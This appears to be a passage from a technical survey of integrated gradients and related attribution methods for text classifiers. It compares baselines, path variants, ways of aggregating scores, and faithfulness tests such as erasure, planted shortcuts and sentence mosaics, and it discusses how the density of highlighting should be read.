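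With padding as the baseline, the discretized version beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of classifier and dataset. On SST2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, the average distance from DistilBERT's path points to the nearest real word fell by about a third. This closeness may not have caused the improvement, since Sanyal and Ren found only a weak correlation between the two, and anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary also beat the straight-line path.

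Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline, and ordinary integrated gradients had the higher comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. This suggests that the bent path had helped mostly by compensating for a poor baseline. He also showed that step 3, which moves the points away from real words so that each number changes in only one direction, is unnecessary because the sum still approximates the integral if the path doubles back. However, Lundstrom and colleagues showed that a path that doubles back can give a negative score to a feature that never lowers the output.

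Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose another way of keeping the points on the path near real words. They report better results than existing methods on almost all their measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

### Changing one word at a time

Both the straight and the discretized path change all the words at once. Halfway along, every word in the sentence is a blend or a substitute, and the sentence as a whole may mean something else or nothing. Enguehard therefore changes a single word at a time:

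1. Choose a word and leave all the others as they are.
2. Use as the baseline the same sentence with the mask token in place of that word.
3. Run integrated gradients on the straight path between the two sentences and add up the word's 768 scores.
4. Do the same for every other word.
5. Divide all the word scores by their overall size, so that only their proportions remain.

In the sequential version, completeness holds for each word separately. Before the division in step 5, a word's score equals the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. In "not good", masking "good" raises F from −1 to 0, so "good" scores −1. Masking "not" raises F from −1 to 2, so "not" scores −3. These scores match those from deletion, and "good" no longer gets a positive score in a sentence whose rating it lowers. However, completeness no longer holds for the text as a whole, because the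 two scores add up to −4 while F changes by only −1 between the empty text and "not good".

Gradients are unnecessary if only one number per word is needed. Running the classifier once on the full sentence and once with each word masked gives the exact unnormalised scores. A 25-word sentence takes 26 runs this way, instead of 1,250 gradient computations at 50 steps per word. The gradients only divide each word's score among its 768 embedding numbers, which step 3 adds back together. Apart from the normalisation, these word scores are the attribution that Madsen and colleagues use for their own model.

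The table gives the comprehensiveness that Enguehard measured on SST2.

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

The sequential version did best in every column, and its scores hardly depended on the choice of baseline. It remained ahead for BERT when both methods had about the same computing time, with 10 steps per word against 250 for the whole sentence. However, the test favours the sequential version because it removes the highest-scored words, and the sequential version scores words by the effect of removing them.

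Sequential scores can also miss words that matter. Take a model in which either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough for a positive verdict:

H = a + b − ab

Here a is 1 if "superb" is present and b is 1 if "brilliant" is present. When both are present, H is 1, and masking only one of them leaves it at 1. Each word therefore gets a sequential score of 0, although together they account for the whole output. Ordinary integrated gradients gives each word 0.5. Reviews often make the same point twice, so this problem is likely to come up in practice.

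### Adding the layers in between

Mersha and Kalita object that all these versions start from the embeddings and ignore how the layers combine the tokens. Their variant runs integrated gradients at every layer, from a baseline for that layer's grid to the actual grid, and adds up each row's scores. It also computes gradients that measure how the class score responds to each attention weight. Multiplying these gradients by the rescaled row scores gives a table for each layer of how strongly every position draws on every other. The method averages this table over the layer's parallel attention units and adds a fixed contribution from each position to itself, because a transformer layer also passes its input on directly. It then multiplies all the layers' tables together to trace influence back to the tokens.

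Mersha and Kalita used a zero baseline and 50 steps, and the general pattern of scores was stable at 25 and 100 steps. In their examples, the highlights were more concentrated on words like "amazing" than those of other methods, which makes them easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. They base their variant's claim to faithfulness on the axioms of integrated gradients, but those axioms apply to the scores before they are rescaled and multiplied. The final scores no longer add up to F(x) − F(x'), so the completeness axiom is not evidence that they are faithful.

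### Testing the settings on agency

Most of these comparisons used film reviews. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested the settings on a different task in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They used BERTAgent, a network based on RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set goals and pursue them. Their 4,735 test texts were tweets about COVID-19, sentences from IMDB reviews, sentences from women's accounts of verbal aggression, and tweets of no more than five words.

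They compared four baselines (zero, padding, mask and the mean of all embeddings in the vocabulary), keeping the special tokens fixed in each. They tried between 50 and 1,000 steps and judged the results by comprehensiveness, sufficiency and approximation error. Sufficiency measures how far the output moves from its original value when only the highest-scored words are kept, so lower is better. The approximation error is the gap found by the completeness check, as a fraction of F(x) − F(x').

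The choice of baseline made little difference to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the mask token was consistently worse than the other three baselines, which were about equal, and the difference was statistically significant. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector, mainly because BERTAgent's output for it was closest to zero at most text lengths. The scores therefore add up to roughly the agency value, which makes them convenient to read. The near-zero output doesn't show that the network treats zeros as an absence of words, since a meaningless input can also produce an output near zero.

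Using more than 50 steps barely changed comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the approximation error kept falling until about 300 steps, which became the recommended setting. A study that uses only erasure tests like these could therefore miss that its word scores don't sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline.

DeepLIFT did worse than integrated gradients on all four sets of texts. So did GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the text and a sample of baselines. Both took about a tenth of the time. The sequential version took ten times as long as integrated gradients, 4.7 seconds per short tweet instead of 0.45. It improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to ten tokens. Aghababaei and colleagues ran it with a zero baseline, and with just 50 steps on the longer texts, so this isn't a direct test of Enguehard's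 version. They left out the discretized version because it needs a lot of computation and gave inconsistent results on RoBERTa.

The two studies contradict each other about the mask token. The type of network can't explain this, because Enguehard's classifiers also included a RoBERTa. The tasks differ, and BERTAgent outputs a graded score instead of a class, but neither study isolates the cause. Until someone does, it is sensible to compute the scores with two baselines and distrust any word whose rank changes with the baseline.

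### From embedding numbers to words

Adding up a token's 768 scores with their signs preserves completeness. Many studies do something else, and the choice can change which token ranks first. In this example, each token has only two embedding numbers:

| Scores of the two numbers | Signed sum | Signed mean | Sum of absolute values | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 and −2.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.90 | 4.17 |
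| +0.5 and +0.4 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The second token ranks first by the signed sum or mean, but the first token ranks first by absolute values or the norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). Absolute values ignore sign, so they include positive and negative contributions that cancel out in the signed sum. The signed mean is the signed sum divided by the number of embedding dimensions, which is 768 for BERT, so both give the same ranking.

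The scores of word pieces can also be added or averaged. RoBERTa's tokenizer splits "unmotivated" into three tokens. If these score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the word scores 0.9 when the pieces are added and 0.3 when they are averaged, so a neighbouring word that scores 0.5 ranks below it with adding and above it with averaging. Aghababaei and colleagues add the pieces, which preserves the total but tends to favour rare and technical words, because tokenizers split those into more parts. Averaging removes this advantage but can understate a word whose meaning comes from one piece.

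Aghababaei and colleagues add up the scores of words that belong together grammatically, so that "not lazy" gets a single colour. For "not good" this would give 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which matches the phrase's effect on the output. They also set to zero any score whose sign differs from that of the text as a whole. The order of the two operations matters, because if the software first drops the +0.5 for "good", the phrase scores −1.5 instead of −1.

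*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also divides each token's score by its frequency in English, to find words that make chatbots refuse harmless requests. This brings out unusual words, which suits that purpose, but it would be a poor choice for explaining "not good". If "not" is four times as frequent as "good", its score drops from three times the size of the score for "good" to three quarters of it.

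### Which output to explain

Suppose a classifier gives the baseline a logit of 0 for both "positive" and "negative". In the text, "superb" raises the "positive" logit by 2 and "flawless" lowers the "negative" logit by 1, and the two words do not interact.

| Output explained | "superb" | "flawless" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for "positive" | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Difference between the logits | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
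| Probability of "positive" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, uses logits by default because softmax makes each probability depend on all the classes. Using logits keeps the evidence for one class separate, but it also gives "flawless" a score of zero, although the word made a positive verdict more likely. With two classes, the difference between the logits determines the probability and doesn't flatten out as the probability does, so it is usually the better choice for explaining why the classifier preferred one label to the other.

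The difference between two logits is also a natural target for decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots. These models have no separate output for each label. They compute a logit for every possible next token, and users turn them into classifiers by asking for a one-word answer. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, told two Phi-3 models to label prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment". They applied integrated gradients to the logit of one answer token minus that of the other, at the position where the answer would begin, with a zero baseline and 50 steps.

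The instructions to the model are part of its input, so they receive scores too. Singh and Chaudhary set those scores to zero afterwards, leaving only the scores for the prompt under study, which don't add up to the full change in the output. The instructions also fade out towards the baseline, so the question itself is missing or garbled along part of the path. Keeping the instructions unchanged in the baseline, as researchers do with the start and end markers, would avoid both problems. The mask token is often not an option for these models. GPT-2, for example, doesn't have one, and Enguehard suggests using padding instead.

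### What a study needs to report

To repeat someone's scores, another researcher needs to know:

- the exact model and the output explained, whether logit, probability or difference;
- the layer where the path starts, and whether the baseline also removes the position numbers;
- the baseline, and which tokens stay fixed;
- the type of path, the number of steps, the rule for approximating the integral, and the remaining completeness error;
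- how the study combines the embedding numbers and the pieces of words;
- anything done to the scores afterwards, such as dropping signs or filtering words.

Health research shows how much these settings vary. *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains a model that predicts whether a kidney tumour is malignant. *Public Emotional and Thematic Responses to Major Emergencies on Social Media, 2024-2025* (Guo, Fan and Guo, 2026) explains one that labels the emotions in comments about disasters.

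| Setting | Fan and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Probability | Logit of the predicted emotion |
| Baseline | Not named in the description of the method | Zero vector |
| Steps | 50 | 50 |
| Embedding numbers | Sum of absolute values | Signed mean |
| Word pieces | Averaged | Left separate |

The number of steps is the only setting they clearly share. Guo and colleagues conclude from the scores that their model's decisions are trustworthy, but their evidence includes word fragments such as "isha" for anger and "har" for worry, the second of which they read as "hardship or harm". Readers can't check that interpretation without seeing the whole words.

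*Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability* mentions a Riemann sum and Gauss-Legendre quadrature as possible ways to approximate the integral. These can give different errors for the same number of steps. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* adds up each medical concept's scores over all embedding dimensions, time points and hospital stays in a sample of 5,000 patients, then adjusts for how often the concept occurs. A concept that raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others could end up with a score near zero.

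Fan and colleagues read high scores for words such as "irregularly" and "huge" as evidence for malignancy, but they had taken absolute values, which removes the sign that separates evidence for malignancy from evidence against it. They also discarded words of one or two letters as trivial, which drops "no" from radiology reports.

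## Experiments that test highlights against the classifier

Researchers can test highlights without asking anyone to judge them, by removing the highlighted words and measuring how the classifier's output changes. They can also train a classifier on data in which they have planted the right answer, or on data that contains nothing to learn. Integrated gradients does well in some experiments and badly in others, partly because of its settings and partly because the experiments measure different things.

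### Removing the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, gave erasure tests the form that most studies now use. A classifier m gives the text x a probability m(x)_j for label j, the label it picked. If r stands for the highlighted tokens, the two measures are

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

Higher comprehensiveness scores are better, as are lower sufficiency scores. A negative comprehensiveness score means the classifier became more confident without the highlighted tokens. The two measures are easy to confuse. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, give the correct formulas but swap the descriptions in their prose.

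Suppose a classifier gives the review "Superb! Must see." a 0.95 probability of being positive. Suppose also that it responds to the phrase "must see" but not to "must" or "see" alone.

| Highlighted word | Probability without the word | Probability for the word alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| "see" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

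"See" is the better highlight by comprehensiveness, because deleting it breaks up "must see", but "superb" is better by sufficiency, because it counts as praise on its own. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change when the input is altered. They conclude that the choice of measure is not neutral and needs to be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a refusal would have stood without a certain phrase has a reason to prefer comprehensiveness.

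Researchers also have to decide how many tokens to remove. DeYoung and colleagues either remove as many as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results of removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The *ferret* library (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) first excludes all tokens with negative scores, then averages over ten steps from 10% to 100%. The same highlight can therefore get two different "comprehensiveness" values.

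Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable either. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models that have four inputs, each equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Each weight is its input's exact contribution to the output, so highlights based on the weights are perfectly faithful. Removing the inputs one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. The second model's average is higher, at 0.90, only because that model relies on fewer inputs.

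Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare classifiers in this way. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for that model and text. Enguehard reports higher scores for DistilBERT than for BERT, but without this rescaling, they are not evidence that DistilBERT's highlights are more faithful. His comparisons of methods on the same classifier avoid this problem.

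### Texts with holes in them

A common objection to tests that remove words, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised for images, is that the output may change only because the altered input is unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this objection too weak, because for one particular trained classifier the removal did cause the change. They object instead that training never determined what the classifier should output for such texts, so the output depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers from which training started. People expect a highlight to reflect what the classifier learned from its data.

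Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. Hiding tokens from the attention mechanism and replacing them with the mask token reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than using the mask token did. The researchers then trained new classifiers on ordinary texts together with copies that had random tokens missing. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, and the new classifiers performed much better on texts with missing tokens. But erasure scores often got worse. The best sets of tokens found by random search had comprehensiveness up to 24 points lower than with ordinary classifiers. A high erasure score may therefore partly reflect the classifier's instability on damaged texts.

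Integrated gradients did badly in this study. When the classifier had to judge the logical relation between two sentences, integrated gradients scored 34 points for comprehensiveness, compared with 82 for LIME and 87 for random search. Random search is a much stronger baseline than a random highlight, because it tries many random sets of tokens, typically with a budget of 1,000 runs, and keeps the set that does best on the test itself. Scoring below it therefore doesn't mean that integrated gradients is worse than chance. LIME's lead is harder to dismiss, although the test suits LIME because LIME also learns its scores from texts with hidden tokens.

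### Comparing a highlight with random deletions

If all deletions damage a text, a fair comparison is a random deletion of the same size. DeYoung and colleagues had already reported a random baseline. On film reviews, LIME's highlights scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and random highlights scored 0.058. On reports of medical trials, with a different classifier, attention highlights scored −0.002 and random ones −0.001, so attention was no better than chance by this measure.

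Basu and Chakraborty apply the comparison to each text separately. They keep the top-scored 20% of tokens, remove the others, and calculate how much of the original output remains, using the output for an empty text as the baseline. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the output than the highlighted tokens do, and 50% is the level expected by chance.

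The experiments also vary how tokens are removed. Deletion takes them out and closes the gaps. Retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other texts, excluding any that indicate a label, so the text keeps its original length. In one example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" scores 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text scores 0.50. With deletion, "gorgeous seductive" scores 0.72, which preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. With infill, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and preserves only 39%. Switching from deletion to infill lowers the win rate from 92% to 68%, although the highlight and the classifier are the same.

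The main experiment tested 56 combinations of seven language models, four English datasets and highlights from either attention or gradients. With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of them. Six of those were between 47% and 50%, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but others were far lower. In some film-review sentences, the gradient highlights included the word "a" but not adjectives such as "gorgeous", and every random set did better. Changing the removal method could also reverse a result. On the sentence-pair task, attention highlights for one Llama model had a win rate of 86% with deletion but 43% with infill. For a Qwen model on the same task, both rates were about 77%.

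Comparing against the deletion of random words largely answers the objection that any deletion would have hurt the classifier's performance. But the damaged texts are still abnormal, and a text without adjectives may be strange in a different way from one without articles. This is a good reason to use two removal methods and to trust a result more when they agree.

Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of their tests on large models because it needs too much memory. On BERT, its highlights preserved 49% of the signal in short film-review sentences, more than attention or the plain gradient but less than LIME's 62%. On full-length IMDB reviews it came last, preserving 15% compared with the plain gradient's 52%. Integrated gradients did not count as significantly better than random on any text in the five datasets.

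That last result doesn't show that integrated gradients is no better than chance on BERT. The BERT tests used 100 random sets per text, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If the researchers applied their correction for multiple testing across all 500 texts of a dataset, none could count as significant unless at least 50 of them reached that minimum. The reported share could then only be zero or at least 10%. The BERT results also don't support Basu and Chakraborty's remark that integrated gradients performs strongly there.

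### Planting a shortcut

Erasure tests have no independent record of what the classifier relied on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings and colleagues created one by adding invented tokens to some of the training texts and setting the label according to these tokens, regardless of the rest of the text. A good method should give the planted tokens the highest scores.

The simplest shortcut was a single token, #0 or #1, that indicated the label. In the second, the token indicated the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, both #0 and #1 appeared, and their order determined the label. The last two resemble ratings such as "7/10", where no single token is enough.

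Bastings and colleagues first checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On new texts containing the shortcuts, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate. They then counted how many of the planted tokens were at the top of each ranking, looking only at the first place for a one-token shortcut and the first two places for a two-token shortcut. The table gives the share of planted tokens found for BERT on IMDB reviews.

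| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, logit, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, mask baseline | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
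| Size of the plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The plain gradient did best here, although integrated gradients was designed to fix its weaknesses. Its success depended on how it combined each token's 768 numbers. The successful version used their overall size, ignoring signs. When Bastings and colleagues used the signed mean instead, the method found only about 40% of the planted tokens.

For integrated gradients, the mask token was a better baseline than padding, as it was in Enguehard's erasure tests. The logit was a better target than the probability. Hase and colleagues used the mask token but explained the probability, so their results may understate how well the method works. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

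With a zero baseline, integrated gradients found exactly the same share of planted tokens as gradient times input in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This is probably because BERT rescales each token's row of numbers to a standard size before the first layer. If the path shrinks the whole row towards zero, including the position numbers, the rescaling undoes the shrinking until the row reaches zero. The gradient then keeps the same direction along the path, so averaging it doesn't change the ranking. A baseline that removes only the words and keeps the position numbers would avoid this.

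The results varied with the type of classifier. On an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, integrated gradients with a zero baseline found 99% of one-token shortcuts in IMDB reviews and 80% of ordered pairs. Using the size of the gradient found only 52% of the pairs. All the figures come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

Planted shortcuts give clear evidence of whether a method can expose one dominant cue, but not of whether its scores are right in an ordinary review, where many words contribute by unknown amounts. A developer who suspects a particular kind of shortcut can still repeat the procedure with their own model and data, and choose the method that finds it.

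### Mosaics of sentences

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) avoids invented tokens by joining real texts with different labels into mosaics. A mosaic might contain two positive and two negative film-review sentences in random order. When the method explains the label "positive", it should give positive scores to the positive sentences and negative scores to the negative ones. The researchers use only sentences that the classifier labels correctly when it sees them alone, so its predictions for them are presumably based on the right kind of evidence.

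The result is the share of total absolute attribution that is positive in the positive sentence or negative in the negative one, after adjusting for sentence length. If a positive sentence gets scores of +0.6 and −0.1 and a negative sentence of equal length gets −0.4 and +0.1, the result is (0.6 + 0.4) / 1.2 = 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5. As a check, Mariotti and colleagues ran integrated gradients on an untrained network and got an average of 0.51.

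The experiments tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers. Integrated gradients used the token for unknown words as its baseline, with the number of steps increased until the completeness error was below 1%.

| Method | Film-review sentences | IMDB reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

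Integrated gradients was the best method overall on mosaics, while the plain gradient, which had won on planted shortcuts, was no better than chance. The plain gradient's results differ mostly because of how the researchers reduced it to one score per word. Mariotti and colleagues used the signed mean, which had also failed to find the shortcuts. The gradient's overall size wouldn't work on mosaics because it has no sign, and a mosaic tests whether the signs are right.

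The mosaic test, on which integrated gradients did well, is easier to pass than the shortcut test. A method gets full marks on it for giving a positive sentence positive scores, even if the highest score is on "the" instead of "superb". The shortcut test scores only whether the right token is at the very top. Integrated gradients may therefore be good at showing which part of a text supports a label but less reliable at identifying the decisive word. Differences in model and baseline could also explain part of the gap between the two results, although the method did well on the mosaics with every baseline Mariotti and colleagues tried.

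Mosaic tests can lower a method's score for correctly finding real criticism in a review labelled positive. Mosaics also string together unrelated and conflicting reviews, which makes them unlike the training data, so the objection about strange texts applies to them as well as to deletions.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of known answer for models that respond to questions about a passage. They choose passages that contradict what the model learned in training, so if the model gives the passage's answer, it must have used the passage, and the highlights should show this. All four highlighting methods they tested did worse on long passages, and when the prompt contained two passages, the highlights depended on which came first.

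### Labels that nobody could learn

Kamp and colleagues studied such preferences using data with no information about the label. They generated texts of 20 tokens and gave each a random label. One set mixed the tokens "table", "the" and a full stop, another consisted of full stops and commas, and a third arranged different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and its newer version, ModernBERT, on 8,000 texts from each set, ten times with different random seeds. As intended, the classifiers did no better than chance on new texts.

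For each of 1,000 test texts, the researchers recorded which token got the highest score. If the scoring had no bias, the top token should fall equally often on each of the 20 positions, and no type of token should be favoured. They measured how far the results departed from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. If the top token fell in the same half of the positions 69% of the time, the result would be about 0.16, and at 95% it would be about 0.45. The table shows their results averaged over the three sets of texts.

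| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

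The plain gradient had by far the strongest preference for certain positions. Integrated gradients was among the most even methods, but the table has two versions of it. The standard formula already multiplies the average gradient by the difference between input and baseline, so the last row may be the standard method and the row above it may be the average gradient without that factor. If so, standard integrated gradients is about as uneven as gradient times input.

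Comprehensiveness and sufficiency didn't reveal the plain gradient's bias in the tests on punctuation marks. Both scores were close to zero for every method because removing tokens hardly changed the output. A sufficiency score of zero normally counts as excellent, so a researcher should check that the classifier has learned its task before relying on the score.

Kamp and colleagues attribute the uneven scores to the highlighting methods, not the classifiers. Their results only partly support this. The output of a classifier at chance level may still depend more on the first token than on the tenth, and a faithful highlight would then favour the first. The classifier alone can't explain the plain gradient's result, because other methods gave more even scores for the same networks. But even scores aren't necessarily faithful, since random scores would be perfectly even too.

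In a second experiment, the classifiers had a learnable task, which was to decide whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and was included with its sentences in all six possible orders. If one sentence contains the strongest signal, it comes first, second and third equally often, so the top-scored token should fall in each sentence position equally often. Both classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

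The departures were now small, but the methods ranked differently. For BERT on causal texts, integrated gradients favoured certain sentence positions more strongly than any other method, although it had been one of the most even methods on random labels. Highlights for BERT tended to favour the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For BERT, LIME mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" or "weaken". For ModernBERT, integrated gradients picked some causal verbs, but also punctuation, articles and topic words such as "temperature".

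BERT may itself give the last sentence more weight, in which case the extra highlighting there is accurate. Kamp and colleagues could test this by deleting each sentence in turn and checking whether removing the last one changes the output most.

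## What dense and sparse highlighting show

Researchers often take sparse highlighting, with only one or two deeply coloured words, to mean that a classifier relies on keywords, and dense highlighting, with colour throughout the text, to mean that it uses context. Singh and Chaudhary interpreted their results this way for two Phi-3 models that they told to separate test prompts from real ones. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens held about 70% of the attribution, and they put this down to formatting cues such as multiple-choice markers. In the larger Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% held about 45%, and they concluded that this model uses context from the whole prompt.

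The density of highlighting can reflect the model, but it also depends on the attribution method and its settings, the length of the text and how strong the evidence is. Colour scaling can also make the highlighting look denser.

### Measuring density

The usual measures start by turning each token's attribution φ_i into a share of the total, ignoring signs:

p_i = |φ_i| / Σ_j |φ_j|

The simplest measure adds up the k largest shares. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) instead uses the entropy of the shares, which it calls the complexity of an explanation:

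H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy is 0 if one token holds the whole attribution, and ln n if n tokens hold equal shares. The effective number of tokens is easier to read:

N = 1 / Σ_i p_i²

If five tokens have equal shares and the others have none, N is 5. Ecologists use this formula to count species and political scientists use it to count parties, because very rare species and very small parties hardly affect the result. The table applies the measures to two ten-token texts.

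| Measure | Shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and seven zeros | Ten shares of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 80% | 10% |
| Three largest shares | 100% | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.64 | 2.30 |
| Effective number of tokens | 1.5 | 10 |

For the sparse text, the squares of the shares add up to 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, and 1/0.66 is about 1.5.

A longer text can reach a higher entropy because it has more tokens. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, therefore normalises entropy. The usual method, dividing by ln n, gives 0.28 for the sparse text and 1 for the even one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares methods that produce different numbers of scores for the same text, so it keeps the same number of top scores from each before computing entropy.

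These measures ignore where the tokens are. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, also measure the spread of positions, using the attribution-weighted standard deviation of the words' distances from the end of the text. If the first and last words of a 100-word text each hold half the attribution, there are 2 effective tokens, but the spread is 49.5 words. Ten neighbouring words with equal scores make 10 effective tokens, with a spread of 2.9 words. A reader could call either text "diffuse", because the first has the larger spread and the second has more effective tokens.

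The measures also ignore how the classifier behaves when words are missing, which effective complexity takes into account. The 2022 review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes effective complexity as the smallest number of top features that must stay in the input to keep the model's loss within a set tolerance. A text can have ten effective tokens and an effective complexity of one if any one of the ten words is enough for the prediction. According to the review, entropy also may not match what people find complex. Ten coloured words in a single phrase may be easier to take in than three scattered ones.

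### How colour scaling changes the picture

Software often divides all the scores in a text by the largest one, so the top token gets the deepest colour. The next table compares this with two other scales. In the last column, a score of 1 gets the deepest colour in every text.

| Scores | Divided by the largest | Divided by the sum | Fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
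| Ten scores of 0.1 | all 1 | all 0.1 | all 0.1 |
| Ten scores of 0.01 | all 1 | all 0.1 | all 0.01 |

When all ten tokens in a text have the same score, dividing each score by the largest gives every token the deepest colour, even if each contributes only 0.01 to the logit. A reader may conclude that every word was important when none was.

Dividing by the sum avoids this but still hides how strong the evidence was, since the last two rows become identical. It helps when comparing models, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* uses it because the size of integrated gradients scores depends on the scale of a model's embeddings. Only the fixed scale separates all three texts. A study that uses another scale can make up for this by printing the total change in output, F(x) − F(x'), next to each text.

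### Does dense colour mean that the model uses context?

A classifier that adds 0.1 to the logit for each of ten words, whatever their order or neighbours, produces an even highlight across all ten without using any context. Another classifier might respond only when "not" and "good" occur together. Integrated gradients gives each of those words half the score, so the highlight has just 2 effective tokens even though the classifier depends on context.

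*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* tests a related question on real models. The researchers measured how well the five highest scores in a passage, after dividing by the sum, indicated whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, the scores from integrated gradients removed about 9% of the uncertainty, while scores from replacing one token at a time with padding typically removed about 20%. The researchers used only ten steps for integrated gradients, and answering from a passage is not quite the same as combining its words. Still, if the five highest scores reveal so little about whether a model used a passage, it is risky to infer from density how it used one.

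Singh and Chaudhary's contrast is also less sharp than it sounds. In a 100-token prompt, there can be at most about 10 effective tokens if five tokens hold 70% of the attribution, and at most about 23 if five hold 45%. So the larger model's scores are also concentrated on a minority of the tokens. Singh and Chaudhary used the same method and baseline for both models, which makes the difference more credible, but they tested only one model of each size.

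### Noise, length and weak evidence

A token that the classifier ignores rarely gets a score of exactly zero. The gradient fluctuates along the path from the baseline to the text, and averaging removes only part of the fluctuation. Suppose one word matters and every other token gets a noise score of +0.05 or −0.05. This noise roughly cancels in the sum of the scores, but not in the shares, which are computed from absolute values.

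| Length of the text | Score of the word that matters | Its share | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1.0 | 69% | 2.1 |
| 100 tokens | 1.0 | 17% | 28 |
| 10 tokens | 0.1 | 18% | 9.3 |

In all three texts the classifier relies on a single word. The highlight still becomes dense when the text is ten times longer or the word ten times weaker.

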